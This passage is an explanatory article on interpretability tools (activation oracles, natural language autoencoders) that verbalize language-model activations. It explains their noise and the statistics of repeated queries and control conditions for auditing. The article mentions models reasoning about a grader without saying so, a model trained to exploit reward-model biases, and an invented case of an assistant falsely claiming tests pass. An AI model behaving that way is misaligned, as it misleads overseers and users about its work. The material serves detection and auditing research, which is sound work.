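# Repeated queries and control conditions for noisy tools that read language models

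## Tools that put a model's internal state into words, and why one answer is not enough

A model-reading tool reports in words what a language model represents internally. Researchers use such tools to look for things a model leaves out of its replies, such as a suspicion that it is being tested or a fact it was trained to withhold. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes their use in safety work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers there found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

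These tools' reports are often wrong and can change from one attempt to the next. One remedy is to repeat the query many times, count how often a given answer appears, and compare that with the count on input that should not produce the answer. How informative the comparison is depends on how the tools work and why their answers vary.

### Activations and activation oracles

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a vector for it called an activation, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 36 layers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 3,600 activations. Activations carry information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to write next, but a person cannot tell what that information is by looking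 at the numbers.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, the target model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made most of theirs by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the target model. To use one, an investigator runs the target model on some text and saves the activations at chosen tokens and at one chosen layer. The investigator then writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question, for instance whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder by adding the saved activation v:

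h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the oracle receives a vector with the direction of v and the length of h. It then writes its answer token by token, as a chatbot does.

The oracle learns this from about a million examples with known answers. In most of them, it has to give the words just before or after an activation. The others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or questions about the instructions that the target model received at the start of a conversation. The method is attractive because the skill partly carries over to questions without an answer key. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and the oracle could sometimes name the word. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech,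 2026) reports that four oracles tested on this task were right on 17% to 65% of samples.

An oracle's wrong answers rarely look wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, and they observed that it often answers even when its confidence is low. The result can be a confabulation, a plausible statement that the oracle did not draw from the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives an example from a model that was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle. The oracle correctly mentioned arrangements, but then described the letters of the word BANANA, which had nothing to do with the problem.

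### Natural language autoencoders and self-report

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a vector. The pair is trained to minimize the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The idea is that if another model can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must contain much of what the activation encodes. The NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

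That objective does not reward true descriptions. This is the central objection in Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which argues that a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they deleted single claims from NLA texts. Removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the trend was noisy, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, so reconstruction is at best a weak check on any one sentence. In one case, the NLA correctly identified the input's theme, Korean historical records, but named a chronicle that the input did not cite. Because of such errors, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the texts for their themes and looking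 for independent confirmation. Bazzani and Mossing later reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a second model rewarded true statements. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the texts became vague.

Taking no question does give NLAs an advantage. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA texts referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. Nobody would have known to ask an oracle about that, and asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker would have suggested the answer.

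A third source is the target model's self-report. The investigator asks the model, for example, whether the conversation it has just had was a test. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which models could sometimes report that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations, and name the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two difficulties with follow-up questions. The model answers with the whole conversation in view, so it may connect clues that it had not connected while writing. The answer also depends on the model's honesty, which may be what the investigator is trying to assess.

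### Why the answers vary

In all three sources, the last step is a language model that writes text, normally choosing its words partly at random. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score z, then draws one token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and the first scores one point higher, the model picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample at T = 1, so ten readings of one activation can give ten different texts. How often an answer appears therefore depends on the temperature, and a comparison between two conditions needs the same temperature in both.

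At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the second token in the example, which had a 27% chance at T = 1, never appears. Ten repeats of a query normally return the same answer, so they amount to a single observation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, though, that commercial services still give varying output at this setting. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B received a fixed prompt at temperature zero, alone and in batches of various sizes. In a batch of eight the output departed from the original at token 58, while the other batches matched it. These differences come from how the computer groups its work. They do not show how strongly an activation supports an answer, so they do not count as fresh readings.

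An investigator who works at temperature zero has to vary something other than the random sampling. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, read 22 separate responses of the target model at six positions in each. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the oracle had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". The question listed the two words in both orders, and the activations came from three depths of the model.

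The choice of what to vary also determines what the count describes. Ten samples from one activation show how much the tool's answers vary for that activation. One reading from each of ten responses gives information about the target model across responses, which is usually what an auditor wants. Observations from the same activation, response or prompt tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering. As a result, twenty readings from two responses contain less information than one reading from each of twenty responses.

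Answers also vary with the wording of the question, sometimes greatly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When Jo kept the activations fixed and changed only the question, correct readings rose from 2 in 16 to 11 in 16. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that oracles built on Qwen models frequently default to "No", whatever the question.

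Results also depend on which tokens and layer the activations come from, and no setting is best everywhere. Torrielli and colleagues tested an oracle for the model Qwen3.6-27B that found the secret word in 6% of cases with activations from halfway up the model, and in 41% with activations from three quarters of the way up. Karvonen and colleagues, working with other models, got better results on secrets at the halfway point. The best choice of tokens varies too. One of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, trained on a narrower set of examples, scored 4.4% on the secret-word task with the whole sequence of activations and 21.6% with one well-chosen activation. Bauer and colleagues found that more activations helped on a different task, explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning. Their oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation alone and 2.10 with the last fifty.

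Finally, a person or a program has to decide which outputs count as correct, such as whether "hockey" passes when the right answer is "ice hockey". Karvonen and colleagues had to list acceptable equivalents for about ten such answers. Free text is harder to grade. Jakkli and colleagues had a language model classify 77 oracle answers, and it classed 49.4% as vague or generic, which leaves a grader little to mark as right or wrong. Automatic graders also make mistakes. Jo first scored the target model's replies with text-matching rules, found that the rules disagreed with human labels on 62.5% of 32 new cases, and replaced them with a language model that agreed with the human labels on 62 of 64.

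Repeating a query averages out the randomness in sampling, but it doesn't correct any bias from the question, the layer or the grading rule, because that bias shifts all ten readings in the same direction.

### Hits, controls and a small example

Suppose that a coding assistant has told a user that all tests pass, and an auditor suspects that the model represents this statement as false. The auditor saves the activation at the last token of the sentence and has an NLA describe it ten times at temperature 1. Three of the ten descriptions mention deception. The other seven are about code, test output and the end of a polite message. The auditor then finds a reply in which the tests really did pass, saves the activation at the same point in the sentence, and takes ten more readings. None of them mentions deception. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

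The auditor could have learned little from a single reading. If each reading of the suspect activation has a 30% chance of mentioning deception, the chance of at least one mention rises to 97% with ten readings (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Even if a single reading had mentioned deception, the auditor could not have known whether the mention was a confabulation.

The terms for describing such a comparison are these:

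| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | An output that contains the answer or theme in question, under a rule that the investigator fixed beforehand | A description that mentions deception |
| Hit rate | Hits divided by queries in one condition | 3/10 for the suspect activation, 0/10 for the control |
| Control condition | The same query on input where the thing should be absent | The reply whose tests did pass |
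| Positive control | The same query on input where the investigator knows the thing is present | A reply in which the model follows an instruction to lie about the tests |
| False-positive rate | How often the tool reports the thing when it is absent | Unknown; the control gives an estimate of 0% |
| Base rate | How common the thing is among the cases examined, before anyone uses the tool | The share of all audited replies in which the model represents its own claim as false |

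The auditor has to define what counts as a hit in advance because many descriptions are borderline. A description that mentions "a test report that may be inaccurate" could be counted as a hit or a miss, and an auditor who decides after seeing which condition it came from can create a difference between the conditions where none exists.

A control condition can reveal errors that repeating a query cannot. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from the target model's activations, and the numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. An investigator who looked at only one problem and kept seeing "12" might have taken the consistency as evidence that the oracle was reading the activations. A second problem with a different answer was enough to show that the oracle tended to produce "12" regardless of the problem.

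A positive control guards against the opposite mistake, which is concluding that something is absent when the tool has failed to detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of the system that scores its answers. NLAs that read a layer just before the middle of the model produced terms for this motive. NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but not the motive, so an auditor using only that layer would have counted zero hits for a motive that was there. If the tool also finds nothing in the positive control, a zero on the suspect activation carries no information.

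The false-positive rate in the table is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten readings. A tool that mentions deception in 10% of innocent readings will still not mention it in any of ten such readings about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The auditor has to get the base rate from a source other than the twenty readings, and it matters most when deception is rare.

With three hits against none, the auditor faces two questions. The first is whether the tool mentions deception at different rates in the two conditions, or whether it could have produced these counts by chance with the same rate in both. The auditor can answer this with a calculation, and more readings make the answer more precise.

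The other question is whether the difference means what it seems to mean, and more readings don't help answer it. If the rates were still 30% and 0% after a thousand readings per condition, luck would not explain the difference. But the suspect reply may come after a log full of the word "failed", and the NLA may have recovered that nearby text from the activation and made up an account of concealment based on it. This is text inversion, in which the tool answers from text it recovers without reading any further internal state. Or the tool may have inferred concealment itself, from a log of failures next to a claim of success. Anthropic warns that an oracle can similarly infer a user's nationality from scattered clues that the target model has but has never put together. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs a different control, such as a reply that follows the same log and reports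 the failures honestly.

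## Three hits in ten against none in ten: the calculation

The auditor first needs to know how often chance would produce three hits in ten against none in ten if the tool's hit rate were the same in both conditions. Statisticians call the assumption of equal rates the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A small p-value is evidence against equal rates.

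### Fisher's exact test

The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a test for small tables of counts that needs nothing beyond counting. Suppose the auditor prints the twenty descriptions on cards, and three of the cards mention deception. If the condition makes no difference to what the tool writes, those three cards could equally well have landed anywhere among the twenty. The number of ways to place three hits among twenty readings is

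(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1140

and the number of ways to place all three among the ten suspect readings is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120.

The chance that all three hits fall in the suspect ten is therefore 120/1140, or 0.105. Placing the hits one at a time gives the same answer, since 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 is also 0.105.

With three hits in total, 3–0 is the split that most strongly favours the suspect activation, so the one-sided p-value is the probability of that split alone, 0.105. The reverse split, 0–3, also accounts for 120 of the 1140 arrangements, so the two-sided p-value is 240/1140, or 0.21. The remaining 900 arrangements are less extreme splits of 2–1 or 1–2. The auditor may use the one-sided value only if they decided beforehand that an excess of hits in the control would not count as a finding.

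Neither value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. No split of three hits between two groups of ten could have given a value below that threshold. The auditor needed at least four hits against none, which gives 0.043.

The calculation assumes that the rates are equal, so it cannot give the probability that they are. The result of 0.105 therefore does not mean there is a 10.5% chance that the difference is luck.

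### Barnard's test and why its answer is smaller

Fisher's calculation treats the total of three hits as fixed. The auditor fixed the number of readings in each condition, but the total number of hits could have been anything from zero to twenty. In 1945 George Barnard proposed a test that lets the total vary. It assumes that all twenty readings are independent and have the same hit rate π, and adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts at least as extreme as the observed pair. Because π is unknown, the test uses the value that makes this sum largest.

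To decide which pairs are "at least as extreme", the test needs a score. The software documentation for SciPy's *barnard_exact* gives a common one, which divides the difference between the two observed rates by an estimate of its random variation:

T = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the observed hit rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings, and p is the hit rate across all readings. For 3/10 against 0/10, p is 0.15 and T is 0.3/√(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.2), or 1.88. The sum is largest when π is about 21%, where it breaks down as follows.

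| Total hits in twenty readings | Chance of this total | Splits with T of at least 1.88 | Chance of such a split, given the total | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 17.7% | None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 3–0 | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 21.7% | 4–0 | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 5–0 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 12.3% | 6–0, 5–1 | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| 7 or more | 10.7% | Gaps of five or more, and 9–5, 10–6 and 10–7 | 2.4% | 0.3% |

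The contributions add up to 4.4%, so the one-sided p-value is 0.044 and the two-sided value is 0.088. Fisher's test uses only the entry for a total of three in the table's fourth column, 10.5%, which is the highest in that column. Barnard's value is much smaller because it averages over all the totals, including those of two or fewer, where no split is extreme enough to count.

The auditor should not put much weight on 0.044 being below 0.05, because the p-value depends on the score used to rank the possible tables. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, describe several such scores. One is the difference between the two rates, with ties broken in favour of the more precise estimates. Another is Fisher's own p-value, which gives Boschloo's test. For the auditor's counts, both also treat the splits 6–2, 7–3 and 8–4 as extreme, which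 raises the p-value to 0.058. Trying several tests and reporting the one that falls under 0.05 does not strengthen the auditor's evidence.

Statisticians have argued for decades about which approach is right. SciPy's documentation recommends Fisher's test only when the experiment fixes both sets of totals, which would mean fixing the number of hits in advance. In its example of a vaccine trial, 7 of 15 vaccinated people and 12 of 15 in the placebo group caught influenza. Barnard's test gives a p-value of 0.034 and Fisher's gives 0.064. Fay and Hunsberger recount an opposing argument by the statistician Frank Yates that the total number of hits contains almost no information about the difference between the rates, so a test may as well hold it fixed. Most of the discussants of Yates's paper, including Barnard, agreed.

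Fisher's test remains valid in the auditor's design, meaning it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the threshold is 0.05, but it misses more real differences than the other kind of test. Fay and Hunsberger suggest Fisher's test for quick calculations and the other kind for more power. The rest of this section uses Fisher's one-sided p-values, which anyone can check with a pocket calculator.

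### How uncertain the two rates are

To judge how large either rate might be, the auditor needs a confidence interval rather than a p-value. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Clopper and Pearson introduced the exact interval in 1934. For three hits in ten, its lower limit is 6.7%, the true rate at which three or more hits would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. Its upper limit is 65%, the true rate at which three or fewer hits would have a 2.5% chance. Three hits in ten are thus compatible with a tool that mentions deception in anywhere from one reading in fifteen to almost two in three.

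The textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 2% to 58% here. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, but ten readings are not many. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small test sets with known success rates to see how often different intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 observations, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The exact interval, by contrast, is usually wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, which runs from 11% to 60% for the auditor's three hits, or a Bayesian interval, which is nearly the same.

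For the control the shortcut fails completely. With no hits the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if ten readings had proved that the tool never mentions deception in an honest reply. The correct bound is easy to derive. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that none of ten independent readings mentions deception is (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

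(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

A tool that mentions deception in a quarter of its readings of honest replies could therefore still have produced the auditor's clean control. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warned against inferring that such a treatment is harmless. (The bound is one-sided. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side and reaches 31%.)

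For larger samples, the upper bound can be estimated without a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation above reduces to np = 3 for n readings. With no hits, the upper bound is therefore roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples above 30. At ten readings it gives 30%, against an exact value of 26%, and at 100 it gives 3%, against 2.95%. The exact equation can also be solved for n. An auditor needs 59 control readings without a hit to show that a tool's false-positive rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

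Checking whether the two exact intervals overlap is a poor way to compare the rates. They do overlap here, since the suspect rate could be as low as 7% and the control rate as high as 26%. But five hits in ten give an interval of 19% to 81%, which also overlaps the control's, and Fisher's test still gives a p-value of 0.016 for five against none. For the two rates to be equal, both would have to be near the unlikely ends of their intervals at once, and the test accounts for how improbable that is.

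### The probability that one rate is higher

Auditors often want a more direct statement, such as the probability that the tool mentions deception more often for the suspect activation than for the control. Fisher's and Barnard's tests cannot provide one, because they treat the two rates as fixed unknowns and assign probabilities only to counts. A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the rates. It starts with a prior, which describes what the auditor believes about the rates before seeing the readings, and then uses the readings to update that prior.

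Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, in which every rate from 0% to 100% is initially equally likely. After k hits in n readings, the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. This gives Beta(4, 8) for the suspect activation and Beta(1, 11) for the control. Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing a few thousand pairs of rates from the two distributions and counting how often the suspect activation's rate is higher.

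Here an exact answer is available. Under Beta(1, 11), the chance that the control's rate exceeds a value t is (1 − t)¹¹. Averaging this over the possible values of the suspect rate gives the probability that the control's rate is the higher one:

(8 × 9 × 10 × 11) / (19 × 20 × 21 × 22) = 7920/175,560 = 0.045.

So the probability that the suspect activation has the higher rate is 0.955.

This sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.105, although the data are the same. Most of the gap comes from the prior. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the real readings in each condition. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 proof that Fisher's p-value is also a Bayesian probability, but with a prior slanted against the finding. In the auditor's case, that prior adds one imaginary miss for the suspect activation and one imaginary hit for the control.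 The probability that the control's rate is higher is then exactly 120/1140, or about 0.105.

The prior matters most for the condition with no hits. With a uniform prior, the auditor's best estimate of the control's rate is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, starts with half an imaginary hit and half an imaginary miss and gives 4.5%. A prior with no imaginary readings puts the rate at zero, and the probability that the suspect rate is higher becomes 100%. All three priors could be called neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that such priors can lead to conflicting advice when an event has not yet occurred, and argue for using real prior information instead. An auditor may well have some, for example from the same tool's earlier readings of honest replies.

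Nor is 0.955 the probability that the finding is real, because the calculation assumes from the start that the two rates differ. Uniform priors on two separate rates give the suspect rate a 50% chance of being higher before the first reading, and give the rates no chance of being equal. That may be reasonable for Bowyer and colleagues' main application, comparing the scores of two language models, since those scores are rarely identical. In an audit, though, it is a serious possibility, and often the most likely one, that the tool behaves the same on both replies.

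Suppose the auditor gives a 50% chance to the two conditions sharing one rate and 50% to the suspect rate being higher, with uniform priors on the rates in both cases. Counts of three and none have a probability of 0.50% if the rate is shared and 1.58% if the suspect rate is higher. The counts are therefore about three times as probable if the suspect rate is higher, which raises the probability of a higher rate from 50% to 76%. If the auditor had started at 10%, because most suspicions of this kind come to nothing, the same data would raise it only to 26%. Choosing a starting probability requires an estimate of the base rate.

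### What more readings buy

If the hit rates stay at 30% and 0% as the auditor takes more readings, the evidence strengthens quickly. The table gives Fisher's one-sided p-value for the original result and several others the auditor might have obtained.

| Suspect activation | Control | Total readings | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/10 | 0/10 | 20 | 0.105 |
| 4/10 | 0/10 | 20 | 0.043 |
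| 5/10 | 0/10 | 20 | 0.016 |
| 6/20 | 0/20 | 40 | 0.010 |
| 9/30 | 0/30 | 60 | 0.001 |
| 3/10 | 0/30 | 40 | 0.012 |
| 3/10 | 0/100 | 110 | 0.0006 |

A result of this size is fragile. If the grader had counted one borderline description differently, the auditor would have had either 4 hits in the original ten, which would have cut the p-value by more than half, to 0.043, or 2 hits, which would have raised it to 0.24.

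In the last two rows, only the number of control readings increases. With 30 control readings, three hits can fall in 9880 ways instead of 1140, and still only 120 of those put all three among the ten suspect readings. In this case, adding twenty control readings lowers the probability of getting such a split by chance almost as much as adding ten readings to each condition. Enlarging only the control is useful when the suspect reply is hard to reproduce, or when one set of honest replies can serve as the control for many suspicions.

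A larger control helps even if it contains some false positives. Three hits in ten against three in a hundred give a p-value of 0.010, which is much stronger evidence than three in ten against none in ten. But once the auditor knows the false-positive rate well, having only ten suspect readings limits the evidence. Suppose the control shows that the tool mentions deception in 10% of honest replies. Ten readings at that rate produce three or more hits 7% of the time, however many control readings the auditor adds. A larger control also doesn't narrow the 7% to 65% interval for the suspect rate.

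With unequal groups, the auditor also has to check how the software calculates a two-sided p-value. SciPy's *fisher_exact* adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. For 3/10 against 0/30, no table in the opposite direction qualifies, since 0/10 against 3/30 has a probability of 41%. The two-sided p-value is therefore the same as the one-sided value, 0.012. Fay and Hunsberger prefer to double the one-sided value, which gives 0.024, because people who find a difference nearly always state its direction.

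### How many readings to plan for

Before running the experiment, the auditor can calculate its power, the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. Suppose the true hit rates are 30% and 0%. The control then never produces a hit, so the power is the probability that the suspect activation produces enough hits for the difference to be detected.

With ten readings in each condition, the auditor needs four hits for a p-value below 0.05. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of four or more hits in ten is 35%, so the experiment would miss significance roughly two times out of three even though the difference is real and large. Three hits, the original result, is the most likely outcome of such an experiment.

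| Readings per condition | Hits needed for p < 0.05 | Chance of getting them | Hits needed for p < 0.001 | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 8 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% | 9 | 11% |
| 30 | 5 | 97% | 9 | 57% |
| 50 | 5 | over 99% | 10 | 96% |

The number of hits needed for 0.05 hardly changes with group size because, with a clean control of equal size, each hit is about equally likely to occur in either condition by chance. Four hits would all occur in the suspect condition about one time in sixteen, just over 5%, and five about one time in thirty-two. In small groups these probabilities are slightly lower, so four hits are enough with up to 15 readings per condition.

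As a result, going from 15 readings per condition to 16 raises the number of hits required from four to five and lowers the power from 70% to 55%. Fay and Hunsberger describe the same effect in smaller experiments, where adding one observation to a group of four reduces the chance of a significant result. An auditor who can take only about 15 readings per condition should therefore calculate the power for the exact number planned.

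Assuming a 0% control rate is generous. If the tool also mentions deception in 10% of honest replies, 30 readings per condition detect the difference only about half the time, instead of 97% of the time. Extra control readings can partly make up for a shortage of suspect readings. If the true control rate is zero, ten suspect readings and 100 control readings give 85% power, because two hits among the suspect readings are then enough for a significant result.

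Low power also makes significant results overstate the hit rate. With ten readings per condition, the auditor needs at least four hits for a significant finding. The hit rate in significant findings is therefore at least 40%, and averages 46%, although the true rate is 30%.

In *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* (2025), Paul Bogdan, a psychologist and neuroscientist who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, advises researchers not to settle for a p-value of 0.02. Among studies with an 80% chance of reaching significance, only about a quarter of the significant p-values should lie between 0.01 and 0.05. A result in that range often means that the experiment was too small and the researcher was lucky. Bogdan also cites replication attempts in psychology, which succeeded 74% of the time when the original p-value was at most 0.005 and 28% of the time when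 it was between 0.005 and 0.05.

Those figures come from a field where each observation may require a paid volunteer, and where researchers have had strong incentives to push results just under 0.05. They don't show how often findings about language models hold up. The practical argument applies better to language models. Another reading usually costs little, so Bogdan recommends collecting more data and aiming for a p-value below 0.001. For the auditor, that means about 50 readings per condition. The auditor should fix the number in advance and analyse the new readings separately, because checking the p-value after every few readings and stopping once it looks good raises the false alarm rate.

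All of these numbers, from the 1140 arrangements to the 50 readings, assume that the readings are independent, meaning that each reading within a condition has the same chance of being a hit regardless of the others. Separate samples at temperature 1 from one activation satisfy this, but they support conclusions only about that activation. An auditor with 50 readings of each activation still has only one reply of each kind as evidence for the broader claim that the tool mentions deception more often when the model misreports test results.

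## Twenty answers to the same question: does agreement mean the answer is right?

An auditor with fifty readings of one activation can estimate how often the tool gives each answer. To test whether the most common answer is usually right, researchers need a task where they already know the correct answer. Torrielli and colleagues used the target models that hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Grading is simple because the oracle either names the word that the researchers trained into the model or does not.

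### The secret-word test

The test uses twenty secret words, including "moon", "chair" and "gold". For each oracle, twenty copies of its target model each hide a different one of these words. The researchers send a copy one of 100 messages, such as "Hint me", and save the activations at the last ten tokens. The oracle receives these activations, without the message, and one of three questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Twenty words, 100 messages and three questions make 6,000 cases per oracle. Only the activations in the oracle's input depend on the secret word, so without them it could be right in at most one case in twenty.

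In each case, the oracle answers twenty times. A program reduces each answer to the first of the twenty candidate words to appear in it, or to the answer's first word if no candidate appears. The most common of the resulting words counts as the oracle's answer, and its share of the twenty answers is the confidence.

Torrielli and colleagues show two cases from the copy of Qwen3.6-27B that hides "blue". In one, the oracle gave the same answer in 15 of 20 samples (75%), and it was right. In the other, its answer appeared in only 2 of 20 (10%) and was wrong. No word appeared more than twice in the second case, so the oracle gave at least ten different answers. The exact 95% intervals for the two shares are 51% to 91% and 1% to 32%, so sampling luck is a poor explanation for the gap. An auditor who accepted only answers with at least 50% agreement would have kept the right answer and dropped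 the wrong one.

### How well agreement predicts a right answer

Two cases cannot show how often such a rule works. Torrielli and colleagues measured this over all 6,000 in two ways.

The first measure is calibration error, which tests whether the confidence can be read as a probability. If 1,000 answers have about 80% agreement and 600 of them are right, the confidence is 20 points too high for that group. The researchers sort the answers into ten groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

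calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in group b − mean confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A low calibration error does not make a confidence score useful. An oracle that is right 22% of the time would have no calibration error if every answer had a confidence of 22%, but the score would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

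The other measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

| Oracle | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
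|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 5.7% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 14.7% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 17.7% | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 13.4% | 0.89 |

At temperature 1.0, agreement clearly gives information about whether an answer is right on all four oracles, but Qwen3-8B is the only one where the agreement rate is close to the probability that the answer is right.

Asking twenty times helps the auditor judge which answers to trust, but it did not produce better answers. A single answer at temperature zero was right in 41.4%, 23.4%, 21.7% and 43.3% of cases, almost the same as the most common of twenty answers.

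Even that indication is an average over twenty words that differ greatly in difficulty. The Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" in 83% of cases and "rock" in 12%. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "song" or "wave", so even high agreement on those words would have been on a wrong answer. These differences matter when an auditor applies a calibration to a new secret. Torrielli and colleagues tried four standard corrections that use labelled answers to convert confidence into probability. On Qwen3-8B, three of them brought the error below 3% when fitted to a random half of the cases. When fitted to ten words and tested on the other ten, the same three raised the error from 6% to over 9%.

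### Temperature and the number of samples

Calibration depends on the temperature, because a lower temperature makes the oracle repeat its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. The table shows the calibration error at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.4% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 45.3% |
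| 0.7 | 9.7% | 21.8% | 33.8% | 26.0% |
| 1.0 | 5.7% | 14.7% | 17.7% | 13.4% |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% | 13.1% |
| 2.0 | Not run | 7.7% | 5.0% | Not run |

At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle was right 22% of the time and its calibration error was 61%. An error that large is possible only if agreement was usually far higher than accuracy. The low temperature made the oracle repeat itself, and an auditor could easily have mistaken the repetition for certainty.

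An auditor who has a few secrets with known answers can use them to tune the temperature. Torrielli and colleagues chose the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on five labelled words, and this brought the error on the remaining words close to its lowest value. For an auditor who is looking for an unknown objective and has no such examples, they recommend 1.0, where the largest error on any oracle was lower than for the other free-text methods they tested. Their table shows an even lower largest error at 1.5 (13.1%), but finding this out required the labels.

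Ten samples give most of the benefit of twenty. On Qwen3-8B, the calibration error was 24.0% with three samples, 13.1% with five, 6.9% with ten and 5.7% with twenty, and AUROC hardly changed after five. Very small samples do badly partly because they can't produce a low confidence. If three answers are all different, each is a third of the sample, so a pure guess gets a confidence of 33%.

Bauer and colleagues used agreement as a filter on the secret-word task, sampling ten answers per case and keeping a case only if at least eight agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were right. The filter kept 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 cases, it would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 right answers and 523 wrong ones. This suits an auditor who wants a short list of reliable claims, but not one who needs to know that nothing is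 hidden, because the filter discards most of the right answers.

The 94% also depends on how often the oracle is right before filtering. By these figures, the filter passes about 39% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. If it passed the same shares on a harder task, where the oracle was right only 5% of the time, about half the answers it kept would be wrong.

### Scoring a list of candidates

When the auditor can list the possible answers, there is a better method than sampling. The software forces each candidate word in turn as the oracle's answer and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the oracle gives to its tokens. If S_w is this total for word w, the confidence in w is

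exp(S_w) / Σ exp(S_v),

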